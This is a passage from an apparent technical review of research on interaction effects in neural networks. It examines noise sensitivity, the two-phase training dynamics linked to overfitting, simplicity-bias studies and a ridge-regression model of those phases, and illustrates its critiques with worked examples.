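Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of trained networks, recomputed the effects many times, and averaged the variance over all sets of each order. This average variance rose roughly exponentially with order. Ren, Deng and colleagues repeated the measurement with a noise level of 0.05 on small networks trained on census records, television news features, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the variance again rose exponentially.

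An amplifying formula explains these results at least as well as fragile patterns do. The average covers every set of a given order, and most of those sets have no pattern that could be fragile, because effects are sparse. If noise of 0.05 is small compared with the distance to the masked value, the product formula predicts nearly linear growth, so something else must have produced the exponential curve.

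Ren, Deng and colleagues also divided the average effect by its variance, and this "relative stability" fell as the order rose. But the ratio depends on the scale of the network's outputs. If all the outputs double, the average effect doubles and the variance quadruples, so the stability halves even though the network responds to noise in the same proportion as before.

A different experiment by Zhou and colleagues looks only at interactions that the network uses:

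1. Take a sample and list its salient interactions.
2. Alter the sample slightly to mislead the network (an adversarial perturbation).
3. Recompute the effects of the listed interactions.
4. For each order, count the share of them that changed sign.

The experiment used AlexNet and VGG-11, both trained on CIFAR-10, and two seven-layer networks trained on the tabular data. The share of interactions that changed sign rose with the order. The paper shows this as curves and gives no percentages in the text.

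This is better evidence than the variance, since a sign change matters more than a change in size and sets with no effect are excluded. But a fixed threshold doesn't make different orders comparable. Suppose an interaction has an effect of 5 units, and the perturbation changes each output by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The effect then changes sign in about 0.02% of cases at order one, 19% at order five and 44% at order ten. Adversarial perturbations aren't random, so these figures only illustrate how sign changes could become more common with order even if no pattern in the network were especially fragile.

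### Fragile patterns or an amplifying formula

Zhou and colleagues themselves attribute the instability to the fragility of complex patterns. When a network checks six patches at once, a change in any one of them can disrupt the pattern. Because real data always vary a little, the same pattern pushes some samples towards a class and others away from it. On this view, the instability is a property of what the network has learned and explains why complex patterns generalise badly.

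Alternatively, the formula may magnify any small difference between outputs, and magnify it more for larger sets. High-order interactions would then look less transferable even if the network had not overfitted.

The matching identity gives a good reason to take the alternative seriously. On the full input, the effects sum to v(N) − v(∅), which involves only two outputs, so the error of the sum has a variance of only 2s². For ten variables, the variances of the separate effects add up to about 59,000s², but almost all of that noise cancels when the effects are summed. A network can therefore have very unstable high-order effects and a very stable output, and whether it generalises depends on the output.

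Chen and colleagues, from the same research group, describe the sensitivity to noise as a possible limitation of the definition. They added Gaussian noise directly to a network's outputs and found that the instability grew exponentially with the order. They also warn that different noise in the input may lead to completely different high-order interactions.

Chen and colleagues found that the search for the AND-OR split is another source of instability. Using one BERT model and one sentence, they extracted the 100 strongest interactions of each type twice, from different starting values, and got only 21% overlap. The network and the sentence were the same both times, so overfitting cannot explain the mismatch. The test is harsh because most inputs have fewer than 100 salient interactions, so the lists must include many weak ones. The 21% figure also combines interactions of all orders.

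Several of the group's papers now try to remove the noise. Ren and colleagues' 2024 procedure adjusts each output by up to 2% of the distance between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input, choosing the adjustments that minimise the sum of the absolute effects. This should help a good deal if the irregularities are small, but it may also remove weak high-order patterns that are real, because doing so can make the sum smaller. Zhou and colleagues' original experiments used the plain AND formula, which has no such step.

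### A control with a known function

One way to separate the two explanations is to take two copies of a function whose interactions are known and add independent random errors to each copy's outputs. The errors are matched in size to the differences between two real networks on the same masked inputs. One then extracts the interactions from both copies with the usual method and measures how many transfer at each order. Neither copy can have overfitted, so any decline with order must come from the measurement. Only a steeper decline in real networks would be evidence about overfitting.

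The simplest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a function of ten variables has no interactions above order two, and each output has an independent error of 0.2% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input. If we use only AND effects and count an effect as salient when its size exceeds 3% of that difference, noise produces the following salient interactions.

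| Order | Possible sets | Standard deviation of the effect | Expected number of false salient interactions | Chance that the other copy has a match with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 385 | 0.3 to 0.8% | almost none | almost none |
| 5 | 252 | 1.1% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 210 | 1.6% | 13 | 3% |
| 7 | 120 | 2.3% | 22 | 9% |
| 8 | 45 | 3.2% | 16 | 17% |
| 9 | 10 | 4.5% | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 6.4% | 0.6 | 32% |

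Errors of 0.2% are enough to create about 58 false interactions per sample, within the range of 10 to 79 interactions that Zhang, Ren and Lou counted in trained networks. These false interactions cluster around order seven, and most would fail a transfer test. The function's true interactions, all of order one or two, would pass easily if they were well above the threshold. Two copies of the same function would thus reproduce the reported pattern, including the hump that *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* describes for interactions that don't generalise, though that paper puts the hump at medium orders, somewhat below seven.

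Real networks don't behave entirely like this. On Tiny-ImageNet, about a third of the effect at order six was shared, far more than the few percent that pure noise would give, so a good part of it must reflect patterns that both networks learned. The evidence for such patterns is thinner at the highest orders. Ren, Deng and colleagues report that on tabular data, the similarity between training and test samples fell from 0.80 at order one to 0.38 at order nine for the census records, and from 0.82 to 0.15 for television news. The ninth-order effects on television news were no more alike than unrelated random averages, which score about 0.17.

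Nobody seems to have run the control with transfer as the outcome, but geneticists have simulated the effects of noise. Poelwijk and colleagues simulated a flat function of 14 variables with random errors and plotted the spread of the resulting effects by order. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, added normally distributed noise to a known function and compared the estimated effects with the true ones. The errors of the subtraction formula rose dramatically with order, whereas effects that average over many variants of the protein stayed precise. These simulations measured how far the estimates were from the truth, but did not test whether the same interactions would reappear in a second noisy copy of the function.

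*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) disputes much of what Park and colleagues conclude about proteins but agrees that direct subtraction is extremely sensitive to noise. Dupic and colleagues point out that this sensitivity comes from the estimation method. When effects up to a limited order are fitted by least squares, each estimate draws on many measurements, so the noise largely averages out. They tested this on a simulated function of 12 variables with interactions up to order three.

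This remedy is less useful for studying overfitting because it works by leaving out the highest orders. Poelwijk and colleagues show that a regression that includes every order gives exactly the same effects as the subtraction formula.

Another option is the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which Dupic and colleagues also discuss. Each of its coefficients is a signed average over all 2^n outputs, so independent errors give every coefficient the same variance, s²/2^n, whatever its order. If high-order coefficients still transferred less between networks, unequal noise could not be the reason, although weaker coefficients would still be harder to detect. However, "order" has a different meaning under this transform. In an example from Dupic and colleagues, two variables raise the output by 1 only when both are present. The AND formula gives the pair an effect of 1 and the single variables no effect,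 but the transform gives the pair and each single variable a coefficient of 1/4.

### Bayesian networks

If noise makes complex patterns hard to use, a network that has to work under noise should contain fewer of them. Ren, Deng and colleagues tested this with Bayesian neural networks, which store a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. To classify an input, one draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the predicted probabilities. They studied only mean-field variational networks, a common type in which each weight has an independent normal distribution.

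For the theoretical argument, the researchers first replace the Bayesian network, whose weights are uncertain, with a standard network that has random noise added to its inputs and early layers, because this is easier to analyse. To check the replacement, they fitted the noise layer by layer and compared the final features of the two networks. The mismatch was between 0.06 and 0.16 on four datasets, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a simple bell curve fitted to the features. They then apply the result that high-order interactions vary more under noise.

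The last step treats training as a regression problem in which each interaction is a feature with a learned weight. Relying on a noisy feature adds error to the prediction, so its best weight is small. More exactly, the best weight is proportional to the feature's average divided by its variance. The proof assumes that different interactions fluctuate independently, on the grounds that two sets usually have little overlap. This is a poor approximation for large sets. With ten variables, for example, any two sets of order six share at least two variables.

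The experiments made three comparisons:

- a trained Bayesian network against a standard network that used only the average of each weight;
- a trained standard network against a Bayesian network built by adding uncertainty to its weights;
- a standard and a Bayesian network trained separately until they had the same training accuracy.

In all three comparisons, high-order interactions were much weaker in the Bayesian network. The first two are weak evidence about learning, because one network in each pair was made by adding uncertainty to the other or removing it. The Bayesian output was an average over ten sets of weights, and averaging smooths out irregularities, which affect high-order interactions most. The separately trained pair, two LeNets on CIFAR-10, is the better test of whether a network avoids complex interactions during training, though its Bayesian network also averages its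 predictions.

Ren, Deng and colleagues did not report whether the Bayesian networks had a smaller loss gap, but they measured accuracy on adversarial examples for two tabular networks. Weight uncertainty raised this accuracy from 75.2% to 77.5% on the census records and from 50.5% to 53.5% on television news. The researchers stress that Bayesian networks can still represent complex interactions. If a task requires them, training can reduce the uncertainty of the weights, and without any uncertainty the network is equivalent to a standard one.

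## When interactions of each order appear during training

A network starts training with random weights, so its first outputs are unrelated to the task. The formula for interactions still gives an effect for every set of variables. In 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues added up these effects at each order and found a spindle-shaped distribution, with most of the strength at medium orders and little at the lowest and highest.

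Training then changes the profile in two phases. First, medium- and high-order interactions shrink until the lowest orders dominate. Then higher-order interactions gradually return. The loss gap stays small during the first phase and widens during the second, so the researchers treat the return of higher orders as the start of overfitting.

### Why an untrained network has a spindle-shaped profile

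Zhang, Lin and colleagues assume that every effect in an untrained network is a random draw from the same bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The average size of such a draw, ignoring its sign, is s·√(2/π), or about 0.8s. Half of the draws are positive, so each set adds half that amount on average, s/√(2π), to the positive strength of its order. With n variables there are C(n, k) sets of order k, which gives

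expected positive strength at order k = C(n, k) · s/√(2π)

The negative strength has the same expected size. The paper gives the constant as √(s/2π), which would be correct only if s were the variance. This error doesn't affect the shape, because the constant is the same at every order.

Ten variables form 252 sets of five, so the total strength at order five is 25.2 times that at order one, even though a single set of five is no stronger than a single variable.

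The assumption that all effects are equally noisy doesn't fit well with the law from the previous section. Under that law, if the noise in the outputs is equal and independent, the variance of an effect doubles with each added variable. The table compares the two assumptions for ten variables, with the strength at order one set to 1.

| Order | Sets | Strength if all effects are equally noisy | Strength if all outputs are equally noisy |
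|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 120 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 210 | 21 | 59 |
| 5 | 252 | 25.2 | 101 |
| 6 | 210 | 21 | 119 |
| 7 | 120 | 12 | 96 |
| 8 | 45 | 4.5 | 51 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Both columns have a spindle shape, with a peak at order five or six. Real untrained networks probably differ from both, because they give similar outputs for similar masked inputs, which should weaken the highest orders. Most kinds of noise should still produce a spindle, so finding one in an untrained network reveals little about the network.

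### The evidence for two phases

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained LeNet, AlexNet and three VGG networks on four image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CUB200-2011 and Tiny-ImageNet). They also trained two sizes of BERT on film reviews (SST-2), and DGCNN, a classifier of 3D point clouds, on the objects in ShapeNet. They trained each network for 512 epochs. For each sample, they used as variables ten randomly chosen image patches, ten tokens, or ten of the 30 clusters into which they had divided a 3D object's points. They found both phases in every network.

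Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment later in 2024 with AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN on the same six datasets. Most networks trained for 256 epochs and DGCNN for 512. They measured interactions on 50 test samples per network and again saw medium- and high-order interactions shrink and then return. They note that the length of each phase varies somewhat with the network's design.

In the repeat, Ren and colleagues gave random labels to 1% of the training samples in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5% in the bird photographs, to make overfitting more visible. This makes the second phase harder to interpret, because some of the late high-order interactions in those networks may come from fitting the wrong labels. The networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the film reviews and the 3D objects went through the same two phases, and the researchers don't mention adding label noise to those datasets.

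In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou reported a further repeat with a single VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. They used a small penalty on large weights, a common way to limit overfitting, and measured interactions on 200 validation images, one from each class. Low-order interactions strengthened first, while medium- and high-order interactions weakened. These then strengthened steadily during what the paper calls the overfitting phase.

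Both repeats measured interactions on images or texts that the network had not trained on. The late high-order interactions therefore change the network's output on new samples, for better or worse, and are not just a record of memorised training samples.

None of the three papers reports repeating a run from a new random start. In their paper's checklist, Ren and colleagues say they left out error bars for clarity, since their experiments mainly reproduce a known phenomenon. The same sequence in so many networks is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the timing of the phases matters for the link with the loss gap, and without repeated runs it's hard to know how much that timing varies.

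### Whether anything really shrinks in the first phase

Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the first phase as the elimination of noisy interactions. The plots can't quite show this, because they count only interactions above a salience threshold, which is fixed at 3% of the distance between the outputs on full and fully masked inputs. That distance usually grows a great deal during training, and the threshold grows with it.

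If the distance is 0.1 before training and 5 at the end of the first phase, the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.15. An unchanged noise effect of 0.01 is then salient before training and far below the threshold afterwards. Ren and colleagues also divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders, to offset what they call the explosion of output values during training. This makes the shapes of the profiles easier to compare, but a medium order can appear to shrink only because the low orders have grown.

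The experiments support a more modest claim, that most of what a network adds to its output in the first phase is of low order, and that these low-order effects soon outweigh the initial noise. Finding out whether the noise itself disappears would require plotting the raw effects at each stage without a threshold.

Ren and colleagues allow that a few of the interactions that disappear in the first phase may return in the second. They would return because the task requires them, not because of the random weights.

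### How closely the phases match the loss gap

The main reason for connecting the second phase with overfitting is that this phase begins when the loss gap starts to widen. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues defined the end of the first phase as the epoch at which the gap started to widen, so the phase boundary and the widening coincide by definition.

In the plots, the profile also looks as expected on either side of the mark. Just before it, most networks had almost nothing except interactions of the lowest orders, and after it the orders rose. This is evidence, but the researchers read it off the plots and did not test it. Ren and colleagues' plots show each network's profile at only six points in training, so the turning point could lie anywhere in a fairly wide range of epochs. In a caption on its project page for both 2024 papers, the SJTU XAI Lab describes the loss gap as "roughly aligned"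 with the two phases.

A proper test would compute the average order, weighted by strength, at every epoch and take its lowest point as the start of the second phase. It would then use a fixed rule to find the epoch at which the loss gap begins to widen. If networks that reach the lowest point early also see the gap widen early, across many networks and random starts, the two events are probably connected. Finding both events in the first part of training would not be enough to show a connection, because the loss gap and the average order both tend to rise the longer a network trains and could rise for separate reasons.

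The loss gap and the measured interaction order could also rise together without the network learning any new patterns. Once a network classifies most training samples correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by making its class scores larger, which makes it more confident. It also becomes more confident in its mistakes on new samples, so the loss gap widens. Larger scores can also raise the measured order when there are more than two classes.

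In a small example with three classes, the true class always has a score of 0. Patch 1 adds c to a, the score of one wrong class, and patch 2 adds c to b, the score of the other. The log-odds of the true class are then −log(e^a + e^b).

| | c = 0.5 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each patch alone | −0.28 | −4.31 |
| Effect of the pair | 0.06 | 3.63 |
| Size of the pair's effect relative to one patch | 22% | 84% |

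Every score in the second column is ten times the score in the first. The network still ranks the classes the same way on every masked version of the input, and each patch still supports the same class. But the pair's effect grows from about a fifth of a single patch's effect to more than four fifths. With more wrong classes and more patches, the same arithmetic produces higher-order effects.

Ren and colleagues' normalisation does not correct for this, because it rescales the effects after the log-odds have mixed the scores. One could instead divide the class scores at each stage of training by a constant that keeps average confidence the same, then compute the interactions from the rescaled scores. If higher-order interactions still returned in the second phase, growing confidence would not be the reason.

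Growth in the scores can't be the whole reason for the two phases, because BERT also went through both on the film reviews. Those reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so the log-odds are the difference between two scores. Multiplying the scores by ten therefore multiplies every effect by ten and leaves the profile unchanged.

### Useful learning in the second phase

Test accuracy was still rising in the second phase, so the widening loss gap doesn't mean that the networks were getting worse. For example, if the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 while the test loss falls from 2.1 to 1.5, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the network has improved on new data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that the network learns useful and overfitted features at the same time, and that the start of the second phase doesn't mean the whole model has become badly biased. Ren and colleagues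 plot the two losses separately and similarly explain that useful features lower both, while overfitted features widen the gap between them.

Stopping at the start of the second phase would thus miss much useful learning. The average order rises throughout the phase, so it can't show when the useful learning ends.

He and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of learning in their May 2025 report by adding the test-trained model. At each stage of training, they took the total strength of a network's salient interactions and calculated the share that came from interactions which transfer to the test-trained model. They call this share the average generalisation power. For most networks, it changed in three phases:

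- **Phase 1:** The initial noise, most of which doesn't transfer, gives way to low-order interactions, many of which do. The share rises.
- **Phase 2:** The network learns interactions of low and higher orders together. The new interactions transfer less and less often. The test loss still falls, but more slowly than the training loss.
- **Phase 3:** The low-order interactions have settled, and the network adds almost only high-order ones, which often fail to transfer. The training loss keeps falling, while the test loss stays about level or even rises.

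The original second phase thus becomes two phases, and only the last of them looks like overfitting in the usual sense.

The average share is not a very good guide to where one ends and the other begins, because it reflects everything the network has learned so far, not just what it has learned recently. The invented numbers below show the difference.

| | New strength | New strength that transfers | Total strength | Share of the total that transfers |
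|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of phase 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| End of phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 60% |
| End of phase 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 42% |

The share falls by about the same amount in phases 2 and 3, but the network's useful strength grows by half in phase 2, from 8 to 12, and hardly grows in phase 3. A better measure would be the share of the newly added strength that transfers, or the test loss.

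Chance matches, which are much more common at low orders, also affect the average share. It would therefore rise when low orders take over and fall when high orders return, even if interactions of every order were equally useful. This doesn't explain why the test loss levels off in phase 3, so the third phase doesn't depend entirely on the transfer measure. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of why the three phases occur. (Ren and colleagues do offer a mathematical account of the original two, which is the subject of the next section.)

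### The detour on the way to a complex pattern

In all these experiments, nobody knows in advance which interactions a network ought to learn. Zhou and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training a small five-layer network on a function with a single known interaction. The input was ten binary variables, each present (1) or masked (0). The target was 1 when all the variables in a chosen set were present and 0 otherwise. They trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs.

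The network usually learned the interaction directly when the chosen set was small. When the set was large, it first learned low-order effects, which are not in the target, then moved on to higher orders and later removed the low-order effects.

Low-order effects can approximate part of a high-order interaction, so the detour makes sense if they are easier to learn. For example, suppose the target is 1 when variables 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. The best approximation without an interaction starts from −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each variable that is present, which gives −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75 when none, one or both are present, instead of 0, 0 and 1. It captures two thirds of the variation in the target, so learning the two single effects reduces the error considerably. Once the network has learned the pair, both single effects have to return to zero.

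When an interaction involves more variables, the low-order effects that substitute for it capture less of the variation. For example, if the target is an AND of m variables, the effects of single variables capture at most m/(2^m − 1) of the variation.

| Variables in the target | Inputs on which the target is 1 | Captured by single effects | Captured by single effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
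| 2 | 256 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 128 | 43% | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 16% | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 3% | 14% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a network is likely to mistake a high-order interaction for a mixture of low-order ones, and that high-order interactions are therefore less likely to generalise. The experiment supports the first claim but can't support the second, because the network trained on every possible input, which left no unseen inputs to test it on. If anything, the low-order effects were the mistakes here, and the network replaced them with the correct high-order interaction.

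The experiment suggests that a network in a normal training run may be left with the low-order substitutes if training stops early or includes too few examples of a complex pattern. That would be underfitting, however, and more training or more data would fix it.

### Why order alone doesn't set the timing

The AND function is a fairly easy case, since every smaller part of it gives the network something to start from. Other functions with equally many variables offer no such help. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity they call the leap. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples.)

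To find the leap of a function of binary inputs, one codes each input as +1 or −1 and writes the function as a sum of products. The leap is the largest number of new variables that a learner has to take in at once, if it works through the products in the best order. An AND of three variables is

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8

which multiplies out into terms such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. A learner can pick up x₁, then add x₂, then add x₃, so the leap is 1. The parity of three variables, which depends only on whether an odd or even number of them is present, is the single term x₁x₂x₃ (up to its sign). The learner has to find all three variables together, so the leap is 3.

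Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the training time for a function that depends on only a few of its d inputs grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that would be on the order of 10,000 steps for the AND and 1,000,000 for the parity. They proved a version of this for a class of functions, using two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs and some extra conditions on the training. They also showed that the network learns the relevant variables in sequence.

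The AND and the parity both have a non-zero interaction of order three, but their predicted training times differ by a factor of about 100. An interaction may therefore appear late because the data contain no simpler pattern that leads to it. Appearing late for this reason does not indicate whether the interaction will hold on new data.

### Other evidence that networks learn simple patterns first

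Researchers outside Zhang's group have found similar sequences using quite different measures of complexity. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Kalimeris and colleagues trained a deep network to tell images in the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from those in the last five. They also trained networks with fewer convolutional layers (layers that detect local patterns in an image) and measured how much of the deep network's performance each shallower one could account for.

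They conjecture that, up to a certain time, a simple network can account for everything the deep network gets right. After that, the deep network keeps what it shares with the simple one and adds to it. The experiments fit this conjecture. When the deep network began to overfit, the performance it shared with each of the simpler networks stayed flat, which the researchers take to mean that the deep network retains the simpler functions during training. They caution that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the network's design and its initial weights.

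This result fits He and colleagues' third phase, in which the low-order interactions have settled and the network builds on them. It also suggests that overfitting adds to the simple patterns without replacing them. A normalised profile can hide this, because the low orders' share falls when the high orders grow, even if the low-order effects stay the same.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks first classify images using simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The networks start using statistics that involve more pixels at once later in training. The researchers call this the distributional simplicity bias. They derived it for a single neuron trained on synthetic data, then observed it in convolutional networks and vision transformers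 trained on CIFAR-10, including some pretrained on the larger ImageNet dataset.

Belrose and colleagues extended this work in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). Early in training, their networks did well on artificial data that matched only the low-order statistics of the training set, but they later lost this ability. This need not contradict Kalimeris and colleagues, since a network can still agree with a simple classifier on real photographs while misclassifying artificial images that lack the finer structure. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) also endorses the view that networks learn low-order statistics first. In its small example with a perceptron (a very simple neural network), training first takes account of means and variances, and third-order statistics then lead to further improvements.

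The order of a statistic is related to the order of an interaction but not identical to it. If the inputs of two classes follow bell curves that differ only in their averages, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, and all interactions have order one. If the bell curves also differ in how pairs of inputs vary together, the log-odds contain products of two inputs, and interactions of order two appear. This correspondence no longer holds when each variable is a whole image patch. A network could recognise an eye from a complicated arrangement of pixels inside one patch, and this would count as an interaction of order one.

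The closest parallel to the work on interactions is in language. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made altered copies of a text collection, each keeping the interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. They found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn interactions among few tokens first. The error for these low-order interactions levels off while the network continues to learn higher-order ones.

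Of these studies, Kalimeris and colleagues' offers the most direct evidence about overfitting, because it follows the network into the stage where overfitting occurs. Refinetti and colleagues and Rende and colleagues mention overfitting mainly as motivation, suggesting that a network might avoid it by starting with simple functions. Their results show that networks learn complex patterns late, which agrees with the second phase, but are not evidence that late patterns are overfitted. In Rende and colleagues' experiment, the high-order interactions come from the text, so a transformer that learns them late is still learning something true about the language.

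## A regression model of the two training phases

A network's weights are still partly random early in training, which could explain why it learns high-order interactions late. This randomness disturbs high-order interactions most, so the network can fit its data best by relying on low-order ones. As the randomness fades, higher-order interactions become useful.

Ren and colleagues turned this idea into a regression model in 2024. In their abstract, they call the result a mathematical proof of the two phases, but in their conference slides they describe it more cautiously as a proof under certain assumptions. Most of the model's predictions depend on those assumptions.

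### From a network to a regression

The model takes one input, such as a photograph with ten patches as its variables, and considers all of its masked versions. By the matching identity, the network's output on a masked version is v(∅) plus the effects of all the sets that are still fully visible. With S for the set of visible variables, this becomes

v(S) = Σ w_T · J_T(S), summed over every set of variables T

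The trigger J_T(S) of interaction T equals 1 when every variable in T is visible and 0 otherwise. The weight w_T is the interaction's effect. The empty set's trigger is always 1, and its weight is v(∅).

This has the form of a linear regression, with the triggers as known features and the effects as coefficients. The triggers depend only on which variables are visible, so they are the same for every network and every input. Ren and colleagues therefore replace training the network with fitting the coefficients. They use only AND interactions, since one can rewrite OR interactions as AND interactions.

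The regression also needs a target. Ren and colleagues use the outputs of the same network at the end of training, and they write its final effects as w*. The error to minimise is

L(w) = the average over all S of (y_S − Σ w_T · J_T(S))²

where y_S is the finished network's output when only S is visible. Minimising this error gives w* straight away, so something else has to keep the weights away from w* during training. That something is noise. Ren and colleagues add a random amount to each trigger, with an average of zero and a variance of 2^|T| · s². The factor 2^|T| comes from the law for noisy outputs, under which the variance of an effect doubles with each added variable. They assume that s² is large at first and falls as training proceeds. For each value of s², the model's prediction is the set of weights with the smallest average error under that much noise.

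### How the noise becomes a penalty

The noise terms are independent and average to zero, so when one averages the squared error over them, only their variances remain:

average error = L(w) + s² · Σ 2^|T| · w_T²

The second term is a penalty on large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression, a standard method for keeping coefficients small. The usual version penalises every coefficient equally. Here the penalty doubles with each order, from 2s² for a single variable to 1,024s² for ten variables together. The best weights are

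ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

J is a table of triggers with one row for each masked version and one column for each interaction. The list c contains the variances 2^|T| · s², and diag(c) is the matrix with that list on its diagonal.

Another disadvantage of high orders in this regression is that their triggers are rarely on. A set of five variables is fully visible in only one of 32 masked versions, so leaving out its effect adds little to the average error. If the finished network had a single interaction, of order k, and the regression could use only that one, the interaction's best weight would be w*/(1 + 4^k · s²). The table shows how much of the final effect the regression would recover.

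| Order | s² = 0.1 | s² = 0.01 | s² = 0.001 | s² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 38% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 61% | 94% | 99% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 13% |

As the noise falls, the orders come in one after another. This is the model's explanation of the second phase.

### A case with two variables

With two variables, one can solve the full regression by hand. Let the final effects be 1 for each single variable, 1 for the pair and 0 for the empty set, so the final outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 3. Write e for the fitted effect of the empty set, a for that of each single variable and p for that of the pair. At s² = 1 the best weights satisfy

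8e + 4a + p = 5

2e + 11a + p = 4

e + 2a + 17p = 3

Without noise, the coefficients 8, 11 and 17 would be 4, 3 and 1. The penalties have added 4, 8 and 16.

| s² | Empty set | Each single variable | Pair | Single effect divided by pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under strong noise, the regression relies mostly on a constant, which has the smallest penalty. The single effects grow next, and the pair's effect catches up last, although all three are equally strong in the finished network.

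In the model, low-order effects also stand in for a high-order one temporarily and then disappear, much as Zhou and colleagues saw when they trained a small network on one known high-order interaction. Suppose only the pair has a final effect, again of 1. As s² falls from 1 to 0.1, the fitted single effects rise from 0.07 to 0.21 and the pair's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.23. The single effects then shrink to 0.16 at s² = 0.01 and to 0.03 at s² = 0.001, while the pair's effect rises to 0.64 and 0.94.

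### What the theorems cover

Each fitted effect is a weighted sum of the final effects. Ren and colleagues measure how strongly the regression can express a given interaction by taking the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They prove that this measure is the same for all interactions of the same order. They also prove that the fitted effects equal the final ones when there is no noise, which follows directly from the formula.

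Proposition 1, the most important statement for the second phase, is that the lists are longer for low orders than for high ones, and that the ratio of the lengths falls steadily as the noise falls. Ren and colleagues do not prove it in their appendix, but they checked it by computing the ratio between neighbouring orders for 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 variables.

The proposition is probably true, since the ratio matches it at both extremes of noise. Without noise, the ratio is 1. As the noise grows without limit, the ratio approaches the square root of 10, or about 3.2, for any number of variables.

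But the lengths describe a typical case, in which the final effects are random and equally strong at every order. A particular network's profile also depends on its own final effects. In the example where only the pair has a final effect, the pair is already slightly stronger than either single variable at s² = 0.1.

### Comparing predicted and measured profiles

Ren and colleagues tested the model on nine of the networks in which they had observed the two phases: six image classifiers, two sizes of BERT and DGCNN. For each network, they proceeded as follows:

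1. Take the salient interactions of the finished network on a sample as w*, and set all other final effects to zero.
2. Choose a noise level and compute the fitted effects.
3. Drop the fitted effects that are smaller than 3% of the distance between the predicted outputs on the full and the fully masked input.
4. Add up the absolute effects at each order, average over the samples and normalise, as for the measured profiles.
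5. Compare the result with the profile of the real network partway through training, and keep the noise level that gives the best match.

Ren and colleagues plot predicted and measured profiles from early, midway and late in the second phase, and conclude that the two match well. They don't report the noise levels they chose or a score for the match. Because they derived the theory for AND interactions but measured AND and OR interactions together, they repeated the comparison with AND interactions alone. They also saw the two phases in BERT models trained on news articles (AG News) and on pairs of sentences (MNLI), but didn't compare predicted and measured profiles for those models.

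A good match is limited evidence for the model, because the model is built with much of the answer already in it. Its target, w*, represents the finished network, so a prediction for late in training only has to stay close to w*, which low noise guarantees. Early in the second phase, high noise leaves mostly low-order interactions. The chosen noise levels fall from one stage to the next, but this isn't independent evidence that noise falls during training, because the measured orders rise and the model can only match that rise with less noise.

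The profiles midway through the phase are a harder test, because a single adjustable number has to produce the right strength at all ten orders. But many other rules that shrink high orders more than low ones might also fit. For instance, one could multiply each final effect of order k by q^k and let q rise from 0 to 1. If this rule fitted the plots equally well, the match would not favour noise as the explanation. Ren and colleagues don't compare their model with any such alternative.

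Choosing the noise level from orders one to three alone and then predicting the rest would be more convincing. Measuring the noise in the network's outputs separately would be better still, because it would leave nothing to adjust.

### Whether noise would penalise high orders at all

The penalty depends on how the paper simplifies the noise variance. The noise law applies to an interaction's effect, which is its weight times its trigger, so finding the noise in the trigger requires dividing by the weight. Ren and colleagues do this in Lemma 1 and get a variance of 2^|T| · s²/w_T². In the assumption that follows, they drop the weight to simplify the proof and set the variance to 2^|T| · s² for every interaction.

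This changes the result completely. If w_T is the weight that the regression is fitting, the noise adds

w_T² · 2^|T| · s²/w_T² = 2^|T| · s²

to the average error, whatever the weight is. A constant has no influence on which weights are best, so the regression would return w* at every noise level and there would be no second phase. The reason is easy to see. When noise comes on top of the outputs, a network can't reduce it by relying less on an interaction. Shrinking the weight only helps if the noise is multiplied by the weight.

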